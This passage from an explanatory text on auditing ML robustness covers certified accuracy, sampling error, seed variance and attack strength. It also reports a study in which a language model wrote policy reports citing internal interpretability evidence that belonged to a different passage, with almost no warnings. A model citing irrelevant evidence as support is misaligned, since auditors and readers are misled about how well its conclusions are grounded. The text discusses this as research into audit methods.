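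The auditor can't claim that 99.8% of photographs withstand every rotation up to 3 degrees, because the test tried only one angle per photograph. For the same reason, the figure doesn't bound the success rate of an attacker who can choose the angle. It also doesn't measure accuracy, because a photograph that gets the same wrong label before and after rotation counts as a pass.

All three findings can be true at once. A summary that gave only the percentages would make 99.8% look the most impressive, although it supports the weakest claim.

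### Common misreadings

Certified accuracy looks exact because each certificate is a proof, but the percentage is an estimate from a sample. For 31% on 500 images, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.31 \times 0.69}{500}} \approx 0.04$$

so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 35%. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images, and *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses the same number. If Salman and colleagues did too, the gap between their 31% with queries and 33% with gradients is only ten images, which could be chance. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 8,200 images, or more than ten days at 110 seconds each. The formula also assumes that the auditor drew the images at random from those the system will meet.

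The certified percentage applies to one set of weights. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on handwritten digits, changing only the random seed, which controls the random choices made in training. The networks averaged 99.5% accuracy, with almost no variation. But when they were each tested on 100 images with α,β-CROWN, the certified share averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. Sampling error on 100 images is only about 5 points, too small to explain that spread. A developer who retrains a certified model needs a new audit, even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

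Choosing the network with the best certified share may not help on new images. Le and Cao split the 100 images in half and compared each network's results on the two halves. The correlation was above 0.96 for digits but as low as 0.31 for photographs of frost on Mars. The weaker figure is uncertain because it comes from only ten networks and 50 images per half.

Certificates for test images also don't cover new ones. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) calls certification a local guarantee, and treats the certified share of a held-out set as an estimate of the share for unseen data. In the wrapper finding, a new photograph falls within a radius of 0.5 only if the root-mean-square difference between its colour values and those of the certified photograph is about 2.3 brightness steps or less. A second photograph of the same sign, taken a moment later, would probably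 differ by more, so the company would have to certify each new photograph as it arrives.

Even then, the label might be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a certificate can't show whether someone altered the input before it arrived. An attacker's altered stop sign can receive a certificate for "speed limit", and a classifier that gives every image the same label would receive a certificate for every image. They also warn that attackers can use certified radii to learn where not to search, and want only trusted people to see them. An auditor can publish the certified share and keep the radii for individual images confidential.

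How much "no failures found" shows depends on the search. A procedure that declares a model robust whenever an attack fails is complete, as Szász and colleagues note, because it never rejects a robust model. But it isn't sound, because it accepts fragile models when the attack is too weak. The auditor should name the attack and its budget, and first run it on a similar model with known failures. If the attack misses those, finding no failures in the audited model is only weak evidence that the model is robust.

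### White-box evidence packages

Internal evidence is harder to report because no single number sums it up and few readers can check it. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) studies a possible format, a package that lists results from interpretability tools as separate entries, each with its source and caveats. The audit report must cite the entries it relies on. The full package combined sparse autoencoder features, logit lens results, steering tests and plain-language guesses about what the activations mean.

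Yoo tested the format on policy analysis, not robustness. A language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies, identifying who must do what and quoting the relevant words. The packages described what happened inside a second model, Gemma 2 2B, when it processed the passage. Qwen wrote ten reports per passage, each with different evidence, for a total of 600. In one of the ten conditions, the package came from a different passage, and Qwen did not know this. Human reviewers scored the reports from four conditions, using briefs prepared without seeing the reports:

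| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key sentences from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Internal evidence alone left correctness almost unchanged and made the reports less grounded in the passage. Supplying both kinds of evidence gave the most useful reports, but those packages had about 23 entries, compared with 3 for the key sentences, so the gain may come from the amount of evidence.

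The swapped packages produced the most worrying result. All 60 reports got the worst score for misuse, yet 39 of them scored 4 out of 5 for correctness, because Qwen could still read the passage. Only 3 of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. Qwen cited 93% of the autoencoder entries when they belonged to the passage and 96% when they didn't, so it seems to have cited readable labels without checking their relevance.

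Yoo also tested which activations affected Gemma's answers by copying activations from one run into another. For one of two question types, activations at the last token of the prompt had a clear effect in two of the model's 26 layers. The effect disappeared when Yoo reworded the prompt. These results give little support to the broad labels Qwen cited.

The passage already contained the answer, so internal evidence from Gemma's activations could add little. Reports without internal evidence could hardly misuse it, so their score of 1.00 was almost guaranteed. When two reviewers scored the same report, their correctness scores matched only 48% of the time, so small differences in the table mean little. Yoo used one small model as the auditor and did not test whether people would make the same mistake.

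The swap is still a useful check for any audit that relies on internal evidence. Before publishing, the auditor can repeat the analysis with internal evidence from an unrelated case. If the conclusion and the stated confidence stay the same, the original internal evidence wasn't supporting them, and the report should be based on the evidence that did.
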